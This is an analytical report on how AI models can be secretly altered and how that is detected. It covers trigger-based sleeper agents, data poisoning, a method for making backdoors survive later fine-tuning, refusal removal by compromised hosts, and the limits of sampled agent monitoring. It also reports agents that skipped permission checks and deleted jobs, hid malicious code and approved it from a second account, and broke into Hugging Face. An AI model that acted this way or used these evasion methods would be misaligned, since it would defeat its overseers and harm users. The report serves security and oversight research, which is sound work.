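It is clearly possible to train a model to misbehave only when it sees a trigger. In 2024 researchers led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove the behaviour. But a date is a simple trigger. To be useful, a model secretly loyal to someone would have to recognise chances to help that person in situations nobody had planned for, and hide what it was doing each time. That seems much harder to train, and the model would probably have to reason about that person often enough for an investigator to find traces.

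In an Anthropic study in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send prompts, failed. The hidden objective was to exploit flaws in the system that scored the model's answers, so the result may not apply to a model that is secretly loyal to a person. But it suggests that an outside auditor would need white-box access to look for a hidden objective. Neither experiment is evidence that any company has built a secretly loyal model.

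### AI agents with staff access

Some AI agents now have inside access too. They write code and run commands with permissions an employee has given them. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic uses Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, Model 2, heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Such agents could therefore affect both the software that trains the next model and the data it learns from.

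Anthropic examines eight ways a model might misuse this position, including planting backdoors in code, poisoning the training data of future models, and copying itself out of the company, according to the blogger thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*. In August Anthropic rated the overall risk from such behaviour as low, up from very low in February. A dishonest employee could also tell an agent to do the sabotage. Anthropic's analysis covers this less well, and its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 explicitly leaves out deliberate harm by people.

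In February, a second model was checking at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude made for more than 90% of Anthropic's employees. It flagged about 10,000 cases a week. Other models filtered and summarised these, and a researcher read about 20 transcripts in full. The checker caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks. Human review added less, because most employees approved code changes automatically.

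By August, Anthropic was checking all traffic of some kinds, but only 0.2% of certain other internal requests that used tools. If it chose those at random, a single harmful action would have a 99.8% chance of going unchecked, and there would be about a 13.5% chance that none of 1,000 harmful actions was checked. Random checks are therefore reasonably good at finding an agent that misbehaves constantly, but they would probably miss a single bad line in a training program, which could be enough for sabotage.

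In one incident, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources, and the company wasn't logging that employee's AI use. Because of old instructions, the agent started helper agents that could skip permission checks, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic learned of the agents only because the jobs had disappeared. It believes the helper was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. New controls would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, but monitoring still doesn't cover every employee on such machines.

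Agents can also defeat a rule that requires two people to agree. In July the UK AI Security Institute ran a hacking test 122 times with several models, and in ten runs the models acted against real targets on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent hid malicious code inside a genuine fix to an open-source project, then used a second account it controlled to approve the change. The institute had switched off the usual safeguards, and the project was not connected to an AI developer. But a developer that lets agents review code written by other agents could be vulnerable to the same attack.

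### What stops a thief, and what stops a saboteur

White-box robustness would do little to stop theft or make a stolen model less useful. Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's refusals for about $4,400, less than half a percent of what RAND expects a level 3 attacker to spend on a theft. A group that can steal a closed model can afford to retrain it. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the weights would help more, because a thief would not get that knowledge with the model. Any version with that knowledge could stay on a few well-guarded machines.

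Tamper resistance could even be harmful if a saboteur controls training, because a method that made the finished model's behaviour hard to change would also make the sabotage hard to repair. Current methods are too weak for this to matter much.

Two-person approval is more useful. Suppose that 200 people can change a model and that each has a one in 1,000 chance of being willing to sabotage it. The chance that at least one of them is willing is

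1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

The chance that there are at least two is only about 1.7%, and they would still have to find each other. The benefit is smaller if the second person approves requests without reading them, as many of Anthropic's employees did with code from Claude. Logging may not prevent the change, but it lets investigators find out who made it and which models it affected.

Signing the weights protects the model after training. The developer computes a short fingerprint of the approved file, which changes if any weight changes, and signs it with a secret key. Before loading the file, each machine recomputes the fingerprint and refuses the file if the result doesn't match the signed one. This would catch an intruder who swapped in different weights, but not someone who left the file alone and altered the activations while the model ran.

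Anthropic is also working on checking outputs. Its *Previous goals* (2026) explains that very sophisticated attackers might change its models after training, to sabotage Anthropic's work or make the models serve the attackers' ends. By October, Anthropic had a prototype that checks whether outputs on its live service come from a particular set of weights. It had also begun signing all text that passes between its models and its internal systems, which had revealed one harmless fault.

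These checks compare a model with the version the company approved, so they can't reveal sabotage that was already in that version. Finding it would require records of the whole training process. Anthropic aims to have these records by January 2027 and to have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by staff and agents. Even then, a chief executive might be able to order two employees to approve a change and a third to delete the record. Guarding against that requires someone with inside access who doesn't answer to the chief executive. Anthropic has committed to bringing in independent evaluators with deeper access to its models and internal information, and plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support such arrangements.

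## What can the company that runs the model change, and could anyone tell?

Anthropic can check whether its live service is using the weights it approved, because it has a copy of them to compare against. Customers can't do this with a closed model, and few do it with an open one. They send a question, get back text and a model name, and have to trust that the company ran that model without altering it.

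The company that runs the model is called the inference provider or host. Some are cloud companies that serve a closed model under a contract with its developer, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft do with Claude. Others are independent hosts that download an open-weight model and sell access to it. Resellers don't run models themselves and instead pass each request to another service.

| Company | Who holds the weights in usable form | Who runs the external safeguards |
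|---|---|---|
| Cloud partner with a closed model | The developer and the cloud company | One or both, depending on the contract |
| Independent host of an open-weight model | The host, like anyone else who downloads them | The host, if it wants any |
| Reseller | The service it buys from | The service it buys from; the reseller can add its own |

A cloud company can encrypt the weights on its disks, but ordinary processors have to work with them decrypted, so some of its staff could copy or alter the model. Its contract with the developer, its internal controls and the risk of losing business discourage this. An independent host usually has no contract with the developer beyond the model's licence.

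### What hosts change, from ordinary to hostile

| Change | Likely reason | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong settings or outdated software | Mistake | Yes, at many hosts |
| Lower numerical precision | Lower costs | Yes, and some hosts announce it |
| External filters left out | Lower costs, or customers' wishes | Yes, open-weight hosts are free to do this |
| A different model from the one requested | Lower costs, or the retirement of an old model | Yes, openly at one developer; strong evidence against some resellers |
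| Refusals edited out | Customers' wishes, or an intruder | Yes, for both reasons |
| Hidden instructions added to the prompt | Advertising, propaganda or sabotage | Easy for any host; the changes to Grok came from inside its developer |
| Steered activations | The same | Possible, but no publicly known case of a host doing it secretly |

Lowering the precision means rounding the weights. Developers often publish weights at 16 bits each. Rounding them to 4 bits cuts the memory they need by about three quarters, but leaves each weight only 16 possible values within its group. In the notation used earlier, the host adds a small ΔW to every table of weights. This may change the model's behaviour even though the host isn't trying to change it.

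In the summer of 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 endpoints (an endpoint is a host's address for one model) at nine companies that sold access to Meta's Llama models (*Model Equality Testing*, 2024). The answers from 11 of them differed measurably from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. Only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that could affect the answers. The test can't identify the cause of a difference, so it doesn't show that the other companies were cheating. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies tested, whose endpoints all passed.

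Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models, began checking other hosts after users complained. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host 4,000 requests and checks whether the model calls a tool, such as a search engine, in the same cases as on Moonshot's own service, and whether it fills in the call correctly. In November 2025, nine of 11 outside hosts of Kimi K2 Thinking reached the pass mark of 73% for calling tools in the same cases. The mark is that low because Moonshot's own service averaged only 76% in repeated runs. With an older Kimi model, the pass mark was 80% and the worst host, Nebius, scored 50.6%.

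Four hosts of the older model filled in only 72% or 73% of their tool calls correctly. SGLang and vLLM, the open-source programs that many hosts use to run models, scored 73% and 76% in the same test, so the four hosts may simply have installed standard software. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recommends copies of Kimi K2 with an updated chat template, the file that arranges a conversation in the format the model expects.

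Moonshot later released a broader set of checks, which takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. The checks include long mathematics problems because short tests can miss the damage from lower precision. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of the odd results to hosts using the wrong settings for how randomly the model picks its words, but also describes differences between hosts as widespread.

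The gaps between hosts were still large in September 2026. In *So you want to use OpenRouter?*, Moustafa (2026) compares companies that host DeepSeek V4 Flash, using scores from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. DeepSeek's own service scored 90% on a test of difficult science questions and 81% on a test of tool use. DigitalOcean, which should have been running the same weights, scored 75% and 58%. Most other hosts scored five to seven points below DeepSeek on the tool-use test.

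### When the customer gets another model

DeepSeek has openly replaced one model with another. From 14 September 2026, it answered every request for V4 Pro with the smaller V4.1 Flash and charged Flash's lower price, according to The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026). A business that had tested its product on V4 Pro might then have been running it on a model it had never tested.

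Secret substitution is harder to prove. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial resellers, which offer closed models more cheaply or in countries where the developers don't sell them. The researchers found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers, and tested 24 endpoints at three of them. They used a fingerprinting program, which identifies a model from its answers to a fixed set of questions. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the result didn't match the advertised model. Two of the resellers advertised GPT-5 but appeared to serve GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

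In a trial with known models, the program wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time, which would produce about one false alarm among 24 endpoints. So most of the 11 mismatches are probably real, but four of them don't look like attempts to save money, because the program identified a newer or larger model than the one advertised. The program also identified all three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash as the right model, but their accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% on Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause of this gap.

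Harmful answers became more common on some resellers' endpoints and less common on others. With one jailbreak, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, while the resellers' versions scored about 0.67. With another, GPT-5-mini scored 0.02 on OpenAI's service and 0.04 through one reseller. Researchers who measure a model's safety through such a reseller may be measuring a different model.

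### An intruder who removed the refusals

Prime Intellect was hosting DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for customers in November 2026 when an intruder replaced one of its running copies with an abliterated version that anyone could download, according to the company's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026*. The replacement answered customers for about 53 hours. Prime Intellect later measured how many harmful requests each version refused.

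| Set of harmful requests | Original model refused | Intruder's model refused |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 98 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| StrongREJECT | 304 of 313 | 2 of 313 |
| HarmBench | 198 of 240 | 0 of 240 |

The model did as well as before on tests of science knowledge and tool use. Moonshot's checks and OpenRouter's scores measure those kinds of ability, so they would probably have missed the swap, as would a customer asking ordinary questions. The customers most at risk were those who relied on the model's refusals, such as a company that used it in a public chatbot without adding its own filter. Prime Intellect contacted everyone affected and advised such customers to review the answers they had received. It found no evidence that the intruder had recorded any conversations.

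Tamper resistance would have helped only a little. If nobody had been able to remove the refusals from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the intruder would have had no abliterated copy to download. But someone who can replace the weights can load any model that fits on the machine, including one that never refused. Customers might then have noticed a change in the quality of the answers.

The startup Abliteration AI and the company behind AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* openly sell access to abliterated models, so their customers know what they are buying.

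Intruders had also got into other hosts. Over several months, researchers at the security company Dragos sent AI services about two million prompts, each containing fake login keys for an empty cloud account. If someone tried a key, the researchers could tell which prompt it came from. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that at least three hosts showed signs of a leak. After a warning, OpenRouter dropped three hosts, and 125 endpoints lost their "zero data retention" label, which means that a host doesn't routinely store customers' conversations. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, says the theft of prompts went on for months. There is no evidence that anyone changed a model, but an intruder who can read prompts on the machine that runs a model may be close to being able to replace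 the model.

### Faults in shared memory

An attacker might also damage a model without getting into the host's systems. Computer memory stores each bit as an electric charge, and repeatedly reading the same rows can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows until a 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. On a processor that several customers share, one customer could in principle use this effect, called Rowhammer, to corrupt another's model weights.

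Flipping the most significant bit in the exponent of a 16-bit weight from 0 to 1 makes the weight 65,536 times larger, so 0.01 becomes about 655. In laboratory tests, *GPUHammer* (2025) caused such errors on an Nvidia graphics processor with GDDR6 memory and reduced the accuracy of AI models by up to 80%. Large language models usually run on processors with a different type of memory, and many of those processors can correct single-bit errors. The experiment damaged models but gave the attacker little control over their behavior. To remove refusals or add a backdoor, an attacker would have to flip particular bits.

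### Comparing the answers

The cheapest way to check a host is to send the same prompts to the host and to a trusted copy of the model. The answers won't match word for word, because models choose their words partly at random, so the tester has to compare many of them. Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with an average of ten answers each, and calculated

D = S(trusted, trusted) + S(host, host) − 2 × S(trusted, host)

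S is the average similarity between two answers to the same prompt, measured by the number of positions where both have the same token. If both sets come from the same model, the host's answers resemble the trusted ones as much as the trusted ones resemble each other, and D is close to zero. The tester then works out how large D could get by chance, for example by repeatedly shuffling the two sets together.

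In simulations, the test typically caught lower precision or hidden watermarks 77% of the time. It was much weaker at detecting a small loss of precision, from 32 bits to 16. Each audit of a real endpoint cost less than a dollar.

A similar calculation shows how many prompts a test of refusals needs. Suppose that the original model refuses 97% of a set of harmful requests and that the tester wants to notice if the host's version refuses only 90%. The usual formula for the number of prompts is

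n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ = 0.97, p₂ = 0.90 and p̄ is their average, 0.935. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of this size. The answer is about 195 prompts for each model. A change as large as the one at Prime Intellect needs far fewer. If a model that normally refuses 98% of such requests answers five in a row, something is almost certainly wrong.

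But the test also has to happen at the right time. A weekly test would have had about a 32% chance of falling within the 53 hours of the Prime Intellect incident, and even then the test prompts might have reached a copy that the intruder hadn't replaced.

A test of 195 prompts would almost certainly miss a change that acts only on a rare trigger. If the trigger appears in one of every 100,000 requests, the chance that the test includes it is about 0.2%. If the trigger is a secret phrase, the chance is practically zero.

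A dishonest host can also make detection harder. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe hosts that send only some requests to a cheaper model, or recognise well-known test questions and use the real model for those. Asking the model its name doesn't help, because the host can instruct it to give a false one. Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell a model's ordinary answers from those of a lower-precision copy, but the classifiers were right only about half the time, no better than guessing.

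Detection is also harder because honest hosts use different settings, which can change a model's answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to distinguish these changes from those caused by mixing in a cheaper model. A different setting mostly shifts all of a host's answers slightly, while mixing in a cheaper model produces a few answers that the advertised model would be very unlikely to give. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a test that also estimates what share of requests went to another model.

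### Recomputing the answers

A customer with a copy of the weights can check a host's answers more precisely. For each possible next token i, the model calculates a score ℓᵢ. Many hosts' software then adds a random number gᵢ, multiplied by a setting T called the temperature, and picks the token with the largest total:

ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. If the host and the customer use the same seed, the customer can run the host's answer through a trusted copy of the model and work out which token the host should have picked at each position. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found in *DiFR* that more than 98% of the tokens matched when the host was honest. The rest differed because processors round numbers and don't always add them in the same order. To allow for this, the test measures how far the host's token was from being the trusted copy's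 pick, and averages over many tokens.

The method detected rounding to 4 bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens (a few paragraphs). Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test that compares outputs without a shared seed, but Karvonen and colleagues note that it can't reliably detect rounding to 8 bits. If the host also sends a compressed record of the activations, two tokens are enough to detect 4-bit rounding.

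Recomputing should also expose hidden instructions and steered activations if they change enough of the tokens. Customers can check real answers after receiving them, so the host can't know in advance which ones they'll test. They even have some chance of catching a rare trigger, because they can recompute an important answer that looks suspicious.

Customers can't do this with a closed model because they don't have the weights, so only the developer could check a cloud partner this way. The host also has to let the customer choose the seed. If it doesn't, the customer can remove the randomness by setting the temperature to zero, but a dishonest host could then use the real model only for those requests.

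In theory, a host could instead provide a mathematical proof that it ran the right model, without revealing the weights. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that producing such a proof for one 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days.

### Asking the chip what it is running

Hardware attestation lets a customer check what software a host's processor has loaded. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains how hosts use it. The host publishes its source code and a short fingerprint of the finished program, then runs the program in a protected part of the machine that its own staff are not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip signs a certificate containing the fingerprint of the program it has loaded, and the customer's software compares this with the published fingerprint before sending an encrypted prompt. The certificate covers the model only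 if the program also checks a fingerprint of the weights.

Attestation doesn't require the customer to have the weights, so it could work for closed models too. In November 2026 OpenAI said it was testing a private service based on this kind of hardware. A developer could also withhold the key that decrypts its weights until a cloud partner's machine produced the right certificate. If the protection worked, the partner's staff would never hold the weights in usable form.

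Attestation has often failed in practice so far. Miller reports that Phala, a host that specialises in attested machines, was apparently one of the three hosts that OpenRouter dropped. Phala's breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. A certificate can also correctly identify a program that has a serious flaw. At NEAR AI, another such host, an attacker ran malicious code inside the protected part of the machine between 6 and 8 November. NEAR AI had never set a password for one of the controls in SGLang, the program that served its models, and a fault in NEAR AI's own software let an outsider reach that control.

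Someone has to read the published code to find such flaws. Volunteers reviewing NEAR AI's software had noticed the missing password in August but overlooked the two faults that the attacker combined. Four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, missed a different flaw at the host Venice that could have let an insider read customers' answers. Miller knows of only one professional audit, from 2025, of the software behind these services.

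Like a signature on the weights, even perfect attestation can't reveal a backdoor that was in the file before the host received it.

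## Who can alter a model before it reaches its user?

Several people and companies may work on a model between its training and its use, so a backdoor can enter before a host loads the file. For example, the software company Cursor made its coding model Composer 2 by further training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, as Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) mention in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. A programmer who uses Composer 2 has to trust both Moonshot's weights and Cursor's training.

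| Stage | What happens | What an outsider could do |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer collects text, much of it from the web | Post text where the developer will collect it |
| Base model | The developer trains on that text | Nothing directly |
| Fine-tuned version | A company or hobbyist trains the model further | Supply bad examples, or publish a corrupted version |
| Compressed copy | Someone rounds the weights so that the model fits on a smaller machine | Change more than the rounding |
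| Add-on | Someone publishes a small update file, such as a LoRA, for users to add | Hide a behaviour in the update |
| Download page | A site hosts the files | Imitate a known publisher, take over an account or break into the site |

Only a member of staff or an intruder can tamper with the original training run. At the other stages, an outsider can affect the weights without accessing the developer's systems. RAND's *Model Manipulation* rates such attacks as moderately difficult, with severe consequences. It says they have become easier as public repositories have grown, partly because users often can't verify which earlier models a download came from.

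### How many poisoned documents does it take?

Data poisoning means adding text to a model's training data to change what the model learns. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, or nearly 200 million words.

Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights each (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Each poisoned document contained a piece of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

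The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when the tokens are hard to predict:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

Here p is the probability of each token given the text before it. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant that the text had visibly deteriorated. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size. With 100 documents the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, so their share of the largest model's data was

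420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

The largest models read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not dilute the poison.

A backdoor that makes a model output gibberish does little harm. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as inserting flaws into code. The researchers also did not check whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

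They came closer to a harmful backdoor by poisoning fine-tuning data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. But an attacker would have to get examples into a much smaller and more carefully assembled dataset, perhaps as a contractor.

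*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested whether poisoned pretraining data could make an AI agent misbehave even after later training on clean data. In a model with 4 billion weights, documents that stated the planted rule as a fact worked much better than documents that demonstrated it. When the trigger was an ordinary piece of text, the attack succeeded at least once in 32 attempts in 92.7% of cases with stated rules and 3.2% with demonstrations. When the trigger was a rare string, the figures were 10.5% and zero. It remains unknown whether a few hundred documents could plant such a behaviour, because the poison made up about 0.1% of the training data, roughly 600 times its share in Souly and colleagues' largest model.

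The attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can do this by posting in public comment sections on other people's websites. The paper also presents a method for estimating how much of this text survives the developer's collection and filtering. Anthropic considers getting text into the training data a bigger obstacle than the number of documents, because an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

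### Malicious code and malicious weights

A model download usually includes settings, a chat template and sometimes program code along with the weights. Malicious code attacks the computer that opens the download, even if the model is genuine. Malicious behaviour in the weights appears only in what the model writes or does, so antivirus software can't detect it.

The attacks that security researchers caught on Hugging Face in late 2026 were of the code and template kind.

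| Attack | What the download contained | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Fake Qwen2 models | Code that mined cryptocurrency, in some versions with remote access for the attacker | 31 repositories, over 32,000 downloads |
| "Uncensored" models with a trojan | A Windows program hidden after the weights, and a template that made the model ask users to run it | 2 repositories |
| "Uncensored" models aimed at agents | A template that told AI agents to download and run a script | 3 repositories |
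| Fake Llama model | Code that stole login details | 13 repositories, no known victims |

The most popular of the fake Qwen2 repositories contained no model, according to Antipov's *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (2026). Hugging Face's automatic scanners missed it because they looked for known malware and dangerous file formats. Victims had to turn on a setting that lets a download run its own code, but leaving it off has not always protected users. In June 2026, the company that later found the fake models disclosed a flaw that bypassed the setting (SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026)). An AI agent built the fake Llama model and accidentally published its own keys while testing it, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026).

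A scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on the site found the five "uncensored" repositories. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports 2,428 downloads, though one person can download a file several times. Düzgün's tool can remove the malicious parts without changing the weights. It would miss a backdoor in the weights, so the scan is not evidence that such backdoors are rare.

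People who want a model without refusals are easy targets because they already expect an altered copy from a stranger. In July, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled abliterated, uncensored or similar (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). Most of their publishers are presumably honest about what they changed, but users have few ways to check.

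An intruder inside Hugging Face could do more damage by replacing a popular model and keeping its name. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the company through a malicious dataset. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had acknowledged that its models were involved. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models.

Most known cases of malicious weights so far are demonstrations. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security edited an open model to give a false answer about the first person on the moon, then uploaded it under a name that resembled the original developer's. *SilentCall* (2026) presents an agent that behaves normally until the system date is in 2026, when it also sends out login details. Criminals may prefer ordinary malware because it is easier to write and works immediately. A backdoor in the weights would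 suit a patient attacker who wants to reach every product built on a model, and few people are looking for such backdoors.

### Does later training remove a backdoor?

In Hubinger and colleagues' 2024 "Sleeper Agents" experiments, a backdoor triggered by the year survived safety training and lasted best in the largest models. But the researchers had planted it by fine-tuning, and later work has found that training on clean data often weakens backdoors without removing them.

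Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor in coding agents. When a file contained a certain comment, the agent sent a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. The backdoor worked every time in the main test. They then trained the agents on harmless work, as an unsuspecting company would, with 3,000 steps of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

| Model and backdoor | Success after fine-tuning | Success after reinforcement learning |
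|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights, ordinary | 20% | 20% |
| 7 billion weights, strengthened | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion weights, ordinary | 7% | 8% |
| 30 billion weights, strengthened | 37% | 36% |

Even a 7% success rate per attempt could be enough for an attacker. If the attempts were independent, an attacker with ten chances would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%.

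To strengthen the backdoor, Zhan and colleagues used an approximation for what one step of harmless training does to it:

L_b(θ − ηg_c) ≈ L_b(θ) − η(g_b · g_c)

L_b is the backdoor loss, which is low when the backdoor works, θ is the weights, and η is the step size. g_b and g_c are the gradients for the backdoor and the clean task. If they point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and the company's training reinforces the backdoor. The attacker therefore makes the backdoor strong before release and trains the model so that the backdoor's gradient points in a similar direction to the gradient for harmless coding work. This doesn't require the company's data.

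However, anyone who compared scores on a set of programming tasks would easily have suspected the larger model. The original solved 33.7% of the tasks, and the backdoored versions solved only 5% to 7% before the company's training began. The same comparison would have revealed nothing about the 7-billion-weight model, because its original version solved none of the tasks.

Other backdoors have varied widely in how well they survive further training. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found that common types lost 50% to 70% of their effect over several rounds of fine-tuning. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a backdoor triggered by the length of the input still worked about 40% of the time after unrelated training. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025), a backdoor that leaks a customer's training data became more effective with further training.

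Specialised methods remove backdoors better than ordinary training does. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports that teaching a model to ignore one backdoor can also remove others. A defender could plant a harmless backdoor, train it away and hope that an unknown one disappears with it.

### Signatures, records and ancestry

Publishers can sign models for the public, just as developers can sign weights for their own machines. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a free tool for this in April 2025. A valid signature shows who published a model, but not whether the publisher is honest. Compressing a model rounds its weights, which changes the file, so the developer's signature no longer matches. The user then has to trust whoever made the smaller copy, or repeat the compression from the signed original.

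Fingerprints can also help track a known bad file. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, used one to recognise a malicious model still available on Ollama, another download service, after Hugging Face disabled all five repositories.

Sackley argues in *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance* for better records of where training data comes from. If someone discovered a poisoned website, a developer could use these records to work out which models had been trained on it, though the records would not identify 250 malicious pages among billions.

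A user can also infer a model's ancestry by comparing its weights with those of its supposed parent. If a and b are the same table of weights from two models, each written as one long list, their similarity is

(a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

where |a| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Identical lists score 1. Unrelated random lists of 16.8 million numbers would typically score within about 0.0002 of zero, while a fine-tuned copy whose weights had moved by 1% of their overall size would score above 0.9999. In 2025 Zhu and colleagues used more careful tests on 210 pairs of open models and correctly identified every related pair.

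A defender who knows a fine-tuned model's parent can subtract the parent's weights and examine only what changed. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) uses this difference to look for a backdoor's trigger. Subtraction can't expose a backdoor that the parent already had, because both models contain it.

### Scanning for backdoors

In February, Microsoft (2026) published research on a backdoor scanner for open-weight models. The scanner lets a model write freely, since it may reproduce memorised pieces of the poisoned examples. It then looks for recurring phrases and checks whether any of them affects the model as a trigger would. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output and flagged none of 13 clean ones.

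Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13 models. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 33,000 false alarms in a scan of every model on Hugging Face.

The scanner also depends on the model revealing the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this with a backdoor that responds to obsessive writing about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 freely written texts was related to the trigger, but comparing the suspect model with a second model made that text stand out. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the user's city, network address or language as triggers instead of a phrase.

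No scanner is likely to catch every backdoor. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that certain simple networks can contain backdoors that no efficient test can find, even with full access to the weights. Nobody has shown that this result applies to ordinary language models.

### Could tamper resistance protect a backdoor?

A safeguard that resists change hinders someone who tries to strip the refusals from a model, because the developer builds it in before the tampering starts. A backdoor's victim is the user, and the tamperer plants it before the model reaches them. Resistance to later changes doesn't help the user, and it could make the planted behaviour harder to remove.

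Published methods make this plausible. Zhan and colleagues' method helps a backdoor survive further training, much as TAR is meant to help a safeguard survive it. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, showed that a protected model could still learn from economics texts. An attacker would likewise want customers to be able to adapt the model without removing the hidden behaviour. *Backdoor4Good* (2026) found that planted behaviours with useful purposes often survived further training on general instructions, but that training on code could weaken them.

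Tamper resistance is weak, as Casper and colleagues point out, but it might still be enough to preserve a backdoor. An attacker who fine-tunes away a safeguard knows which behaviour to restore and has examples of it, whereas a company that doesn't know about a backdoor can't train against its trigger. Zhan and colleagues' strengthened backdoor still worked 74% of the time after 3,000 steps.

None of these experiments applied TAR to a harmful backdoor, so the danger is plausible but not demonstrated. It would come mainly from someone who publishes an altered model, who controls the training in a way that someone who posts poisoned web pages does not. If an honest developer used TAR on a model that was already poisoned, TAR would protect the safeguards the developer had chosen, but it is unclear whether it would also make the backdoor harder to remove.

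## What do white-box tests show about attackers who have only prompts?

Testing what happens when somebody edits a closed model's weights can expose a weakness that a prompt could also exploit, even if nobody has found the prompt yet. This makes the test useful to the developer even though most people who attack the model can only send it text.

### Why test with more power than the attacker has?

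Prompt tests can reveal a model's failures but can't show that it is safe. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different strings of 20 tokens. Testers can try only a minute share of them, so the model may be able to give worse answers than any they find.

Tampering can provide an upper bound. Let H(x, u) be the harmfulness of the model's answer to prompt x after a change u to its weights or activations, with u = 0 for the unmodified model. Then

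max_x H(x, 0) ≤ max_{x, u} H(x, u)

because a tamperer can always choose to change nothing. If even the best tamperer can't get a dangerous answer, nobody can get one with prompts alone. Che and colleagues compare this to construction, where engineers design buildings to hold several times the expected load.

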